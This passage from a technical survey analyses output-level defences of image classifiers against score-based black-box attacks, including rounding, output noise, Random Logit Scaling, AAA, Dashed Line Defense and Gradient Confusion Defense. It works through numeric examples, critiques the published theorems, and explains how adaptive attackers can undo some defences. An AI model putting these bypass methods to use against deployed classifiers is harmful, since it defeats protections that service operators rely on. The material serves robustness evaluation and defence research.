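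A failed attack is harder to interpret. A defence could return 10 minus the true margin whenever the true margin lies between 0 and 10. The alteration that lowered the cat image's margin from 4 to 3.7 would then appear to raise it from 6 to 6.3, so Square Attack would reject it. The attack would continue to reject changes that lower the true margin and keep those that raise it, and the defence would look nearly perfect. But an attacker who kept the changes that *raise* the returned margin would recover every comparison available on the undefended model, because the defence removes no information about these margins.

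Athalye and colleagues called the white-box version of this problem obfuscated gradients. The defence deprives the attacker of useful gradients, so gradient-based attacks fail even though adversarial examples remain. They distinguished shattered gradients (missing or wrong because of operations such as rounding), stochastic gradients (which vary with random choices made at test time), and gradients that vanish or explode in very deep computations. Of nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven completely and one partially.

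One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The jumps between strings have no usable gradient, and the developers' own attack left accuracy at 50% on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues left the defended network unchanged but computed gradients using a smooth approximation of the encoding, which reduced accuracy to 0% at the same budget. Another defence randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it, and its developers' strongest attack left accuracy at 32.8%. Averaging the gradient over the random choices reduced accuracy to 0.0%.

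These were white-box defences, so they are only analogous to altering the scores, though the analogy is close. Reversing or rounding the scores corresponds to shattering, and adding noise corresponds to randomisation.

With most defences, researchers have to infer whether a better result comes from a more robust model or from an attack that the defence has disrupted. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) calls this distinction nontrivial. Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs, such as black-box attacks outperforming white-box ones, and many later papers treated the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that the signs do not cover every case and cannot provide that proof. Researchers do not have to make this inference for an output-level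 defence that preserves labels, because all of its effect comes from making the attacker's search harder. The open question is how much of that effect remains when the attacker changes the search.

Altered scores also interfere with a standard test for obfuscated gradients. Evaluators use score-based attacks when a model's gradients look suspicious, because these attacks do not need the gradients. Carlini and colleagues note that thresholding the outputs can stop these attacks too, and advise adding at least one label-only attack and one transfer attack.

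They also insist on adaptive attacks, which the evaluator designs with knowledge of the defence. Running one does not guarantee a sound test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen published defences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, although the developers of almost all of them had tried adaptive attacks. Often the developers had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

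One of their recommendations, that the attacker's loss should be consistent, applies directly to altered scores. A loss is consistent if a better value always corresponds to a stronger attack. In the reversed-margin example, the returned margin is inconsistent, so even a perfect optimiser would fail if it minimised it. The adaptive attacker has to compute another quantity from the returned scores that follows the true margin. Here, the attacker only has to negate the returned margin. For a better defence, finding such a quantity may be difficult or impossible, and the attacker cannot tell which from a failed attempt.

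Evaluators should also combine the results of several attacks image by image, as Athalye and colleagues recommend. If two attacks each leave accuracy at 60% but succeed on entirely different images, accuracy against both combined is only 20%.

### What the attacker knows about the defence

Chen and colleagues argue that stopping the attacks outsiders can easily run against a deployed model is a goal in its own right, and that not every defence must be judged by worst-case robustness. They concede that their defence doesn't improve worst-case robustness or help against label-only or transfer attacks, which they consider inefficient or unfeasible in practice. They also warn that AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks for measuring worst-case robustness, would give their defended model a higher score than it deserves.

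They also describe attacker and defender as "double-blind". The attacker does not know the model or whether anything is altering its scores, and finding out takes extra queries and considerable manual work. Testing under such conditions has a precedent. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) mentions a competition at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in which attackers had no access to the model and did not know which defence they faced.

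Carlini and colleagues accept part of this position. They say that the purpose of a defence should shape its evaluation, and that an attack refutes a defence only if it stays within the conditions the defence claims to cover. Chen and colleagues never claimed to stop label-only attacks, so by that rule a successful one does not refute their defence. But Carlini and colleagues reject the assumption that the attacker doesn't know about the defence. They apply Kerckhoffs' principle, that a system must remain secure when its design is public, to black-box settings too. They call resistance to an attacker who is unaware of the defence "an absolute bare-minimum".

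The principle allows secrets that the defender can easily replace and the attacker cannot extract by querying. Fresh random numbers for each query qualify, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker who knows what output to expect can subtract it. The fixed settings of a deterministic output-level defence also fail to qualify if queries can reveal them. The general design of such a defence is rarely secret. Chen et al. and Fu et al. have both published their code, so the only unknowns are whether a particular service uses one of these defences and with what settings.

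Discovering the defence may also take less effort than Chen and colleagues suggest, because the attacker needs to do it only once per service, not once per image. Suppose an attacker gradually blends a cat photograph into a dog photograph and queries the model at each step. On an undefended model, the margin shrinks to zero as the label changes. With the margin reversed, the model's reported confidence that the image is a cat rises, then switches abruptly to equally high confidence that it is a dog. A couple of dozen queries would expose this. A subtler defence would take longer to detect. Even so, Fu and colleagues report that the weakness in the first version of Chen and colleagues' defence was found through a reviewer's comments, which suggests that someone who knows the design may not need much effort to get around it.

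An attacker can sometimes succeed without knowing about the defence. In *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018), the attacker sees the target's logits but does not know that a defence is in place. The attacker queries many noisy copies of each image, trains a substitute network to reproduce the logits, and runs a gradient attack on the substitute. This method defeated two defences that obfuscate gradients, one of them thermometer encoding. Both defences returned the model's true logits, whereas an output-level defence would corrupt the data used to train the substitute, so the result does not show that the attack would defeat an output-level defence.

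The two sides also disagree about whether making an attack more expensive counts as a defence. Athalye and colleagues argue that if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one, robustness has not increased. That is persuasive when the attacker runs the attack on their own machine. On a commercial service, every query costs money and may attract attention, so a tenfold increase could deter some attackers even though every adversarial example still exists. But this benefit has to be measured against attackers who adapt, because one who can restore the old comparisons by reversing a sign pays almost nothing extra. Fu and colleagues therefore judge each defence by its lowest accuracy across four versions of Square Attack, three of which depart from the usual rule for accepting changes.

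## How the output-level defences work

An output-level defence can withhold part of the score vector, add random noise to the scores, or recompute them so that changes in the margin look larger, smaller or reversed. The attacker then works with the returned margin, which is computed from the scores the attacker receives.

The cat image with logits (5, 1, 0) illustrates all these defences. Suppose the attacker finds a change that lowers the cat logit to 4.5 and leaves the other two unchanged. The true margin falls from 4 to 3.5, and the true scores go from (0.976, 0.018, 0.007) to (0.960, 0.029, 0.011). On an undefended model, Square Attack would keep this change. A defence succeeds at this step if the returned margin stays the same or rises, because Square Attack then discards the change.

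### Withholding: rounding, top-k scores and labels

Rounding to $d$ decimal places replaces each score with

$$p'_i = \frac{\operatorname{round}(10^d\, p_i)}{10^d}.$$

When scores are rounded to three decimal places, the attacker computes margins of 3.99 and 3.50 for the two cat images. With two decimal places, the scores become (0.98, 0.02, 0.01) and (0.96, 0.03, 0.01), and the margins become 3.89 and 3.47, so the attacker still sees the improvement. With one decimal place, both images get (1.0, 0.0, 0.0), and the rounded scores don't change until the true margin falls below about 3.26. Square Attack therefore discards every improvement too small to change them. From a margin of 4, a single change would have to lower the margin by about 0.74 for the attack to make progress.

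Rounding never reverses the order of two classes, but it can produce a tie. Scores of 0.501 and 0.499 both become 0.50, and the service then has to break the tie using the unrounded scores to preserve the label.

*Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation* (Aithal and Li, 2021) argues that rounding is a poor defence, and reports that two gradient-estimation attacks succeeded just as often with two-bit scores as with full-precision ones. This is surprising because, if the four values of a two-bit score are evenly spaced, the cat's rounded score stays at 1 until the unrounded score drops below 5/6, and an attacker who takes tiny steps would measure no difference. The result probably depends on how the rounding was done, so it is weak evidence about a service that prints one decimal place.

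A service can also return only the $k$ highest scores. This hardly affects an untargeted attacker, who needs only the top two to compute the margin. Even with $k = 1$, the attacker sees the cat's score drop from 0.976 to 0.960. The attacker can also bound the margin, because the runner-up's score is at most the remaining probability and at least that probability divided equally among the other classes. For the first cat image, the margin is between 3.69 and 4.38. With a thousand classes, the bounds are about 6.9 apart.

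A targeted attacker loses more information, because the target class's score is missing until that class enters the top $k$. Aithal and Li describe how Ilyas and colleagues avoided this problem. The attacker starts from an image of the target class, so that class already ranks high, and gradually makes the image resemble the original.

At most, a service can withhold the whole score vector and return only the label, which is the same for both cat images.

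### Adding noise to the scores

In *Thwarting Finite Difference Adversarial Attacks with Output Randomization*, Khan, Park and colleagues (2020) proposed randomising the output layer. Their method trades accuracy for robustness because it can change the predicted label. For some types of randomness, they can bound the probability of introducing an error by choosing the distribution's parameters.

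Aithal and Li's 2021 defence has a simple formula. If $F(x)$ is the vector of scores, the service returns

$$F'(x) = F(x) + v, \qquad v \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I),$$

with fresh Gaussian noise $v$ for every query. Aithal and Li call $F(x)$ "softmax logits", but they mean the probabilities, and the noise goes on those.

Suppose $\sigma = 0.01$. The two cat images have gaps of 0.958 and 0.931 between their cat and dog probabilities, and each gap picks up noise from both scores. Ignoring fox, an attacker who compares the two noisy gaps gets their order wrong about 9% of the time. If the change had lowered the true gap by only 0.01, the order would be wrong about 49% of the time, which is close to chance. The noise therefore hides small improvements from the attacker but has little effect on large ones.

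Adding noise to the scores hinders gradient estimation most, because this method relies on very small score differences. Aithal and Li measured how much the scores of classes other than the top one changed between two opposite query points. On Inception v3, with a step of $10^{-5}$, the average difference was $5 \times 10^{-8}$. Noise with $\sigma = 0.0001$ is 2,000 times as large, but still far too small to matter to someone reading the scores. An attacker needs many queries to average it out.

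The noise can push scores below 0 or above 1. Aithal and Li took the absolute value of negative scores and clipped scores above 1. The noise can also change the predicted label if the top two scores are close. When they differ by 0.01, noise with $\sigma = 0.01$ reverses their order about 24% of the time.

When noise displaced the original top class in their tests of score-based attacks, Aithal and Li added more positive noise to that class until it came first again. They did not do this in their tests of label-only attacks, so only the defence they tested against score-based attacks is label-preserving.

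In another test, noise that was almost exactly proportional to the scores gave little protection. Proportional noise multiplies every score by the same factor, which cancels when the attacker takes the ratio of two scores. The returned margins would still be 4 and 3.5.

### Boundary Defense: noise only at low confidence

Aithal and Li (2022), in *Boundary Defense Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, later restricted the noise to inputs on which the classifier is unsure. With a confidence threshold $\theta$, the service returns

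$$F_{\mathrm{BD}}(x) = \begin{cases} F(x) & \text{if } \max_i F_i(x) > \theta,\\ F(x) + v & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

with every value clipped to lie between 0 and 1. The noise has $\sigma = 0.1$, ten times the value in the example above. They recommend a threshold of 0.3 for ImageNet, and 0.7 for CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits.

In the cat example, both top scores, 0.976 and 0.960, are above either threshold, so the attacker receives the true scores and keeps the change. With $\theta = 0.7$, the noise starts only once the attacker has lowered the cat logit enough to bring the true margin down to about 1.16. By then the attacker has used accurate scores to cover most of the distance to the boundary. The advantage of this design is that most honest users never encounter the noise, because their images get confident predictions.

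Boundary Defense can deliberately change the label. A label-only attacker has to query images close to a boundary between classes, where small alterations flip the label. If the label flips at random there, the attacker can no longer use it to work out which alterations matter.

Aithal and Li argue that a score-based attack must also pass through a stage where every class has a low score. This is plausible for a targeted attack on a thousand classes, where the original class can lose much of its probability before the target gains much, and the paper's main experiments are targeted. But an untargeted attack may move probability directly from cat to dog. If those two classes hold nearly all of it, the higher score never falls much below 0.5, so a defence with a threshold of 0.3 never adds noise.

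Later comparisons use the name Boundary Defense for a different defence. Javeri and colleagues add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the logits, and Dashtbani and colleagues also describe noise on the logits, but neither description mentions a confidence threshold. Logit noise of that size would affect the cat images immediately. An attacker comparing the two returned margins would get their order wrong about 40% of the time, again ignoring fox. Results for this version may not apply to Aithal and Li's original design.

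### Random Logit Scaling: one factor for all the logits

Random Logit Scaling, or RLS, is also random but never changes the label. For each query, Dashtbani and colleagues draw a positive number $m$ and multiply all the logits by it:

$$z' = m z, \qquad m \sim \mathcal{U}(a, b).$$

By default, $m$ is equally likely to lie anywhere between $a = 0.5$ and $b = 10$. Multiplying by a positive number keeps the logits in the same order, so every class keeps its rank. The ratio of two scores becomes

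$$\frac{p'_i}{p'_j} = \left(\frac{p_i}{p_j}\right)^m,$$

and the returned margin is $m$ times the true one. The factor no longer cancels, as it did when the noise was proportional to the probabilities.

A true margin of 4 can be returned as anything from 2 to 40, and a true margin of 3.5 as anything from 1.75 to 35. If the attacker queries each image once and compares the results, the better image appears worse about 43% of the time.

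Square Attack is affected even more, because it compares each new image with the lowest margin seen so far. If the first cat image gets a factor of 0.5, its returned margin is 2. The better image then returns a lower margin only if its own factor is below 0.571, which has a less than 1% chance of happening. One unusually low factor can therefore stall the search for a long time, while the attacker discards helpful changes along with harmful ones.

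RLS often hides the scores almost completely. With a factor of 0.5, the cat image's scores are (0.821, 0.111, 0.067). With a factor of 10, its second score is about $4 \times 10^{-18}$. If the service prints three decimal places, any factor above roughly 1.93 gives (1.000, 0.000, 0.000). About 85% of draws are that large, so on most queries this attacker learns only the label. Javeri and colleagues, who measure gradients under RLS, suspect that it turns some score vectors into a single 1 and zeros, which leaves almost no gradient to follow.

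The choice of distribution can affect the predicted label, because a negative factor would reverse the order of the logits and put the least likely class first. Dashtbani and colleagues therefore set a minimum of 0.2 when they tried Gaussian factors.

### Adversarial Attack on Attackers: reversing the margin in intervals

Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), a defence by Chen and colleagues, always returns the same answer for the same image, unlike RLS, which returns a different answer each time. AAA makes the returned margin rise where the true margin falls, so a greedy attacker moves in the wrong direction.

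Reversing the whole range at once would make confident predictions look doubtful and doubtful ones look confident. To limit the distortion, AAA divides the range of margins into intervals of length $\tau$ and reverses the trend inside each one separately. If $l$ is the true margin, the midpoint of its interval is

$$l_{\mathrm{atr}} = \left(\left\lfloor \frac{l}{\tau} \right\rfloor + \frac{1}{2}\right)\tau,$$

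where $\lfloor\cdot\rfloor$ means rounding down. With $\tau = 6$, the first interval runs from 0 to 6 and its midpoint is 3. The one half in the formula keeps the midpoints away from zero, where the label would change.

The linear form reflects the margin in this midpoint:

$$l_{\mathrm{lin}} = l_{\mathrm{atr}} - \alpha(l - l_{\mathrm{atr}}).$$

With the default strength $\alpha = 1$, a true margin of 4, which is one above the midpoint of 3, is returned as 2, one below it. A true margin of 3.5 is returned as 2.5. An attacker who lowers the true margin from 4 to 3.5 has brought the image closer to the boundary, but sees the margin rise by 0.5 and discards the change.

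To return a margin of 2, the defender can lower the cat logit from 5 to 3 and leave the others unchanged, which gives scores of (0.844, 0.114, 0.042). For the improved attack image, lowering the cat logit to 3.5 gives (0.899, 0.074, 0.027). The returned cat score rises from 0.844 to 0.899, although the true score falls from 0.976 to 0.960.

AAA also includes a calibration step, omitted from the formulas and numbers here, which moves the top score towards a more accurate confidence. With that step, no simple formula gives the altered logits, so Chen and colleagues find them with 100 rounds of numerical optimisation. Because the solution is approximate, AAA can occasionally change a label.

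In the linear form, the returned margin drops abruptly at the edge of each interval. For example, it is almost 12 when the true margin is just above 6, and almost 0 when the true margin is just below 6. An attacker who crosses this edge sees an improvement and correctly keeps the change. But any further reduction in the true margin within the new interval raises the returned margin, so the attacker can make progress only with a change large enough to flip the label.

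How well the defence works in this example depends on the period. Dashtbani and colleagues and Javeri and colleagues both test AAA with a period of 4, not 6. With that period and the linear form, the step from 4 to 3.5 crosses an edge, so the returned margin drops from 8 to 0.5 and the attacker keeps a change that helps the attack.

The abrupt drop also makes the linear form easy to recognise, so Chen and colleagues designed a smoother version:

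$$l_{\mathrm{sin}} = l - \alpha\tau \sin\!\left(\pi\left(1 - \frac{2(l - l_{\mathrm{atr}})}{\tau}\right)\right).$$

The default strength is 0.7. At a true margin of 4, the sine is 0.866, so the formula subtracts $0.7 \times 6 \times 0.866 \approx 3.64$ and returns 0.36. At a true margin of 3.5, the sine is 0.5, so the formula subtracts 2.1 and returns 1.4. The attacker again sees a clear rise and discards the change.

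The sine curve reverses the trend only near the middle of each interval. With the default settings, the returned margin rises as the true margin falls from about 4.28 to 1.72, which is 43% of the first interval. Elsewhere, the two margins fall together. An attacker who starts at a true margin of 6 would therefore make progress until it reached 4.28, where the returned margin has a local minimum of 0.19. Smaller true margins then look worse to the attacker, because the returned margin stays above 0.19 until the label is about to flip.

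The strength can't be much higher, because above about 0.73 the formula gives a negative margin at some points, and returning that margin would change the label.

### Dashed Line Defense: jumping between two lines

Both forms of AAA have stretches where the returned margin consistently rises or falls. Fu and colleagues argue that any such stretch can mislead either an attacker who minimises the returned margin or one who maximises it, but not both. Their Dashed Line Defense (DLD) therefore jumps between a rising line and a falling one.

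DLD uses the same intervals as AAA. Let $b = \lfloor l/\tau \rfloor\tau$ be the lower edge of the interval, and let $h$ be a number between 0 and 1. The two lines are

$$l_{\mathrm{high}} = b + h\tau + (1-h)(l-b), \qquad l_{\mathrm{low}} = b + h\tau - h(l-b).$$

The two lines meet at the lower edge and spread apart as the true margin grows. A smaller true margin gives a smaller returned margin on the high line and a larger one on the low line.

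A fixed set $S$ determines which line applies. DLD computes how far along its interval the true margin lies, as a fraction $(l-b)/\tau$, and uses the high line if the fraction is in $S$. Otherwise it uses the low line. In their experiments, Fu and colleagues set $h = 0.3$ and

$$S = (0, 0.02] \cup (0.04, 0.06] \cup \dots \cup (0.96, 0.98].$$

With a period of 6, each piece is 0.12 wide in the true margin, so a small change in the image can move it to the other line.

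A true margin of 4 has a fraction of 0.667, which is outside $S$, so the low line gives $1.8 - 0.3 \times 4 = 0.6$. At a true margin of 3.5, the fraction is 0.583, also outside $S$, and the returned margin is 0.75. The attacker discards the change because the returned margin has risen from 0.6. At 3.7, between these two true margins, the fraction is 0.617, which is in $S$, so the high line gives $1.8 + 0.7 \times 3.7 = 4.39$.

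The next table lists the returned margin at several true margins, with $\tau = 6$ and the settings above. The RLS column gives the range of possible values.

| True margin | AAA-linear | AAA-sine | DLD | RLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 | 11.5 | 8.6 | 8.15 | 3.25 to 65 |
| 5.5 | 0.5 | 3.4 | 0.15 | 2.75 to 55 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.36 | 0.6 | 2 to 40 |
| 3.7 | 2.3 | 0.89 | 4.39 | 1.85 to 37 |
| 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.75 | 1.75 to 35 |
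| 2 | 4 | 5.64 | 3.2 | 1 to 20 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 2.6 | 2.15 | 0.25 to 5 |

Suppose an attacker starts at a true margin of 3.7, where DLD returns 4.39. A change that lowers the true margin to 3.5 returns 0.75, and the attacker correctly keeps it. From then on, any image in the same interval with a smaller true margin looks worse to the attacker, whichever line it falls on. A change that lowers the true margin to 2 returns 3.2, so the attacker discards it. A change that raises the true margin to 4 returns 0.6, so the attacker accepts it and the search drifts away from the boundary.

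An attacker who maximises the returned margin makes only temporary progress. Lowering the true margin from 3.5 to 2 raises the returned margin from 0.75 to 3.2, so the attack seems to be working. But on the high line, the returned margin rises with the true margin, so the attacker next accepts a change that raises the true margin back up to 3.7.

In both cases, the attacker gets past the defence by making a change large enough to leave the interval, or by landing on the right line often enough. Fu and colleagues expect landing on the right line repeatedly to become very unlikely over a long search.

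AAA-linear is a special case of DLD. If $h = 1$ and $S$ is empty, only the low line remains, and it becomes $b + \tau - (l-b)$, the reflection in the midpoint. Making the pieces of $S$ very wide has a similar effect, because the returned margin then follows one line for a long stretch.

Fu and colleagues change only the highest logit. For the first cat image, they lower the cat logit from 5 to 1.6, which gives scores of (0.571, 0.313, 0.115). The returned margin can be up to $h\tau$ (1.8 here) larger than the true margin, or almost 6 smaller. It is positive whenever the true margin is, so cat remains the predicted class.

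A random version picks the high line with probability $p$ at each query. Repeated queries with the first cat image would then sometimes return 0.6 and sometimes 4.6. Fu and colleagues introduced this version to make their proofs tractable, and they say it is easier to bypass.

### Gradient Confusion Defense: using the network's Jacobian

AAA-linear, AAA-sine and DLD compute the returned margin from the true margin alone. Two images with the same true margin therefore get the same returned margin, even if different changes would move each one across the boundary. The Gradient Confusion Defense (GCD) by Javeri and colleagues also uses the Jacobian $J$ at the image, the matrix that records how fast each logit changes with each pixel value.

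Write $f$ for the true probability gap between the top two classes, and $\tilde f$ for the same gap computed from the returned scores. An attacker who estimates gradients wants the gradient $\nabla_x f$ but obtains $\nabla_x \tilde f$. GCD looks for returned scores $\tilde y$ that solve

$$\min_{\tilde y}\; \langle \nabla_x f, \nabla_x \tilde f\rangle \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\hat y - \tilde y\|_1 \le \xi,$$

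where $\hat y$ is the true score vector. The inner product is negative when the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions. The budget $\xi$ limits the sum of the changes to all the scores. At the default of 0.5, GCD can move up to a quarter of the total probability between classes.

The problem is circular, since the gradient of the returned gap depends on how the defence will alter the scores of neighbouring images. Javeri and colleagues break the circle by assuming that the altered logits change with the image in the same way as the true ones. They then compute a target direction,

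$$g^* = -J^{\mathsf T} J\, \nabla_z f.$$

If the attacker could take the step that lowers the true gap fastest, the logits would change in proportion to the entries of $g^*$. GCD chooses returned scores whose gap would *rise* as much as possible under those changes.

In the cat example, GCD's output no longer depends on the margin alone. Suppose the attacker's best step lowers the cat logit by 0.3, raises dog by 0.2 and lowers fox by 1. The true logits go from (5, 1, 0) to (4.7, 1.2, −1), and the margin again falls from 4 to 3.5. Fox's logit falls faster than cat's, which the defence can exploit by inflating fox's score. It can return (0.73, 0.02, 0.25), which still ranks cat first and stays just within the budget.

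If the attacker takes the step and the altered logits change by the same amounts, the returned scores become about (0.82, 0.04, 0.14). The cat's returned score has risen by nine percentage points, although its true score fell from 0.976 to 0.968. The attacker also sees the cat's lead over both dog and fox grow. The logit changes are invented, and a real defender would recalculate the alteration for the new image. But the example shows why the Jacobian helps, since the defender needs it to identify fox as the class to inflate.

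Javeri and colleagues solve for the returned scores numerically, then divide them by their sum so that they add up to 1. If another class has overtaken the original top class, GCD swaps their two scores so that the predicted label stays the same. These last two steps come after the optimisation and can apparently push the total change in the scores over the budget. On 1,000 ImageNet images with a budget of 0.5, the total change averaged 0.58 and reached a maximum of 1.25.

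Javeri and colleagues also measured the angle between the true gradient and the gradient implied by the returned scores. On ten CIFAR-10 images, over 100 rounds of Square Attack, the average was about 25° to 28° with GCD and 8° to 10° with AAA-sine. On ImageNet, GCD produced larger angles, many of them near 50°. When the angle is below 90°, the inner product is positive, so the attacker's direction still lowers the true gap, but less efficiently. GCD therefore seems to slow the search more often than it reverses it.

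AAA's small average of 9° is harder to explain. A defence that computes the returned margin from the true one can only keep or reverse the gradient's direction. If the measurements tracked the logit margin, this average would mean about one reversal in twenty rounds. The sine formula reverses the trend over roughly 40% of each interval, so reversals should be more frequent.

GCD is an output-level defence in a weaker sense than the others. It changes only the returned scores, but to compute them the defender has to differentiate through the network for every query. RLS, AAA and DLD need only the differences between logits, so they could run on a separate machine that receives only full-precision scores. GCD's numerical search also becomes slow with many classes, so on ImageNet Javeri and colleagues optimise only 20 of the 1,000 scores, those with the ten highest and ten lowest entries in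 the target direction.

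## What has been proved, and what the altered scores still reveal

Fu and colleagues prove theorems about how much DLD's altered scores hinder an attacker, and Javeri and colleagues do the same for GCD. Dashtbani and colleagues prove only that RLS preserves the order of the classes, and that a factor above 1 raises the top score and a factor below 1 lowers it. They state that RLS has no certified guarantee of robustness.

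The theorems about DLD and GCD concern attackers who treat the returned scores as true. An attacker who knows the defence's formula can instead try to calculate the true margin from the returned one, which takes one line for some of these defences.

### DLD: a tiny bound and a large success rate

The first DLD theorem covers the random version, which uses the high line with probability $p$ at each query. Let $c$ be a limit on how much one step of the attack can change the true margin. The theorem has three assumptions:

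- Within the perturbation budget, any two images at most a distance $r$ apart have scores that differ by less than $c/2$ in every class.
- The attack never moves the image by more than $r$ in one step.
- The clean image has a true margin of at least $\tau$, the period.

An attacker who accepts only changes that lower the returned margin then succeeds with probability at most

$$p^{\lfloor (\tau - c)/c \rfloor},$$

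even with unlimited queries. With $p = 0.5$, a period of 6 and an illustrative $c$ of 0.5, the exponent is 11 and the bound is about 0.0005, or one success in 2,000 attempts.

The proof concerns an attacker crossing the lowest interval, where the true margin lies between 0 and 6. Once the attacker accepts an image on the low line, every image with a smaller true margin looks worse, so the search is stuck unless a single step can flip the label. To cross the interval in steps of less than 0.5, the attacker must therefore land on the high line at least 11 times in a row, each time with probability one half.

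In the experiment by Fu and colleagues, the standard Square Attack succeeded on 29.8% of images against the random version on WideResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, and on 27.7% against the deterministic version. The attacker had only 2,500 queries per image, yet the 29.8% rate was about 600 times the illustrative bound. That rate is compatible with the formula only if $c$ is above 2, where the exponent drops to 1 and the bound rises to 0.5. So either single steps change the margin by much more than 0.5, or many images start with margins below 6.

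Both are likely. A margin of 6 means the top score is about 400 times the second. Fu and colleagues chose correctly classified images without requiring any margin. For an image that starts at a margin of 2, the same argument with $c = 0.5$ gives a bound of only 1/16.

The assumption about small steps fails more completely, because Square Attack begins by shifting every pixel value by the full ℓ∞ budget. The distance $r$ must therefore be at least the budget, so every image the attacker may use lies within $r$ of the original. If $c$ is below 6, the first assumption keeps the margins of all these images within $c$ of the original margin, which is at least 6. No margin can then be negative, so there is no adversarial example. If $c$ is 6 or more, the bound is at least 1 and excludes nothing. So for Square Attack under an ℓ∞ budget, the theorem gives a useful bound only for images that have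 no adversarial example within the budget.

The theorem is better suited to attacks such as SimBA, which change the image a little at a time. For very small steps, the deterministic version needs no probability. With the default settings, each piece of the low line covers 0.12 of true margin, so an attacker whose steps change the margin by less than 0.12 cannot skip a piece. To use either result on a real network, a defender would need a value for $c$. Fu and colleagues point to an existing method for verifying this kind of robustness but report no value of $c$ for the networks they test.

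Their second theorem concerns an attacker who switches between minimising and maximising the returned margin whenever the search stalls. Under the same assumptions, the expected number of switches is at least

$$2\left\lfloor \frac{\tau - 2c}{c} \right\rfloor p(1-p),$$

which is 5 with the same numbers. In the experiments, the attacker switches after 23 failed proposals in a row, so five switches cost 115 queries, less than 5% of the budget. An attack could meet this bound and still succeed on every image. Fu and colleagues note that their real attacker does worse than the bound suggests, because the proof assumes that every proposed change improves the image.

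### GCD: how often the attacker decides wrongly

Javeri and colleagues prove a lower bound on wrong decisions in random search. A wrong decision means accepting a change that raises the true probability gap, or rejecting one that lowers it. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the gradient of the true gap $f$ and the gradient of the returned gap $\tilde f$. For a random Gaussian step of scale $\mu$ in an image with $d$ pixel values,

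$$P(\text{wrong}) \ge (1-q)^2\left[\frac{\theta}{\pi} - \frac{\mu d}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\left(\frac{L}{\|\nabla f\|} + \frac{\tilde L}{\|\nabla \tilde f\|}\right)\right].$$

The constants $L$ and $\tilde L$ limit how fast the two gradients can change. The theorem describes a defender who answers each query truthfully with probability $q$. GCD always returns altered scores, so its $q$ is 0.

The main term comes from geometry. A small step lowers the true gap if it points to one side of a plane perpendicular to the true gradient, and lowers the returned gap if it points to one side of a second plane. The planes meet at the angle $\theta$, so a share $\theta/\pi$ of all directions lowers one gap but not the other.

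The same geometry implies that if the attacker accepts a tiny step whenever the returned gap falls, the expected reduction in the true gap is $\cos\theta$ times what it would be without the defence. The table applies both formulas to the angles that Javeri and colleagues measured.

| Angle | Where they measured it | Wrong decisions | Progress per query, relative to no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9° | AAA-sine, CIFAR-10 average | 5% | 99% |
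| 25° | GCD, CIFAR-10, low end of the average | 14% | 91% |
| 28° | GCD, CIFAR-10, high end of the average | 16% | 88% |
| 50° | GCD, typical of many ImageNet measurements | 28% | 64% |
| 84.4° | GCD, ImageNet, the largest they cite | 47% | 10% |

At angles of 25° to 28°, about five in six decisions remain correct, and the attacker needs only 10% to 13% more steps. That increase is far too small to explain why GCD cut Square Attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 by more than two thirds, since the attack used only about a ninth of its query budget on average against the undefended network. Most of the effect must come from something other than the local angle. One possible cause is that the returned gap has local minima, which stop a search that accepts only improvements on the best value so far.

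The correction term also makes the theorem hard to apply to Square Attack. On CIFAR-10, $d$ is 3,072, and a Gaussian step as long as a full perturbation at ℓ∞ = 0.05 has $\mu = 0.05$. At an angle of 26.5°, the bound is then positive only if the sum in the inner brackets is below about 0.0024, which means the gradients could change by no more than about 0.25% of their length per unit of ℓ2 distance. Real gradients probably change much faster. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry found a cosine similarity of 0.9 between successive gradients, which corresponds to a turn of 26° in one step. For large steps, the bound is therefore likely to be negative, in which case it doesn't guarantee any wrong decisions.

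### Why a looser upper bound proves little

For gradient-estimation attacks, Javeri and colleagues prove a different kind of result. Let $A$ be the average squared length of the true gradient over $T$ steps of the attack, and $B$ the average inner product of the true and returned gradients, both slightly smoothed. Then

$$qA + (1-q)B \le \frac{C}{\sqrt T}, \quad\text{so}\quad A \le \frac{C}{q\sqrt T} - \frac{1-q}{q}B.$$

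The factor $C$ depends on the size of the image, the perturbation budget and how steep the two functions are. Javeri and colleagues count the attacker as successful when the true gradient becomes short. They argue that a negative $B$ raises the right-hand side, so the attacker needs more steps to bring the gradient's length below a given threshold.

But the right-hand side is only an upper bound on $A$. Raising it weakens the guarantee that the attack converges, without showing that the attack converges more slowly. Proving that a defence slows the attack would require a lower bound on $A$ or on the number of queries.

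Fu and colleagues argue that an earlier analysis by Qin and colleagues (2021), who defend networks by adding random noise to the input image, needed lower bounds but obtained only upper bounds. They also consider its assumptions too restrictive, since both the model and its derivative must change at a limited rate. The first objection applies to the GCD result too. Fu and colleagues' own theorems avoid it because they give an upper bound on the attacker's chance of success and a lower bound on the number of switches.

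The GCD inequality also places no separate limit on the true gradient when $q$ is 0, the setting GCD uses, because the term with $A$ disappears and leaves $B \le C/\sqrt T$. The argument also works only if $B$ is negative, but all the average angles that Javeri and colleagues report are below 90°, where the inner product is positive. By their own reasoning, a positive $B$ would help the attacker, because it lowers the upper bound on $A$ for any $q$ above 0.

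A small gradient also does not mean that the label has flipped. For an image with logits (15, 1, 0), changing the top logit by one unit changes the probability gap at a rate of only about two millionths, so the gradient may already be small enough to count as success before the attacker makes any queries.

### Recovering the true margin from AAA-linear and DLD

The remaining calculations follow from the published formulas. They are not results of attacks on real networks.

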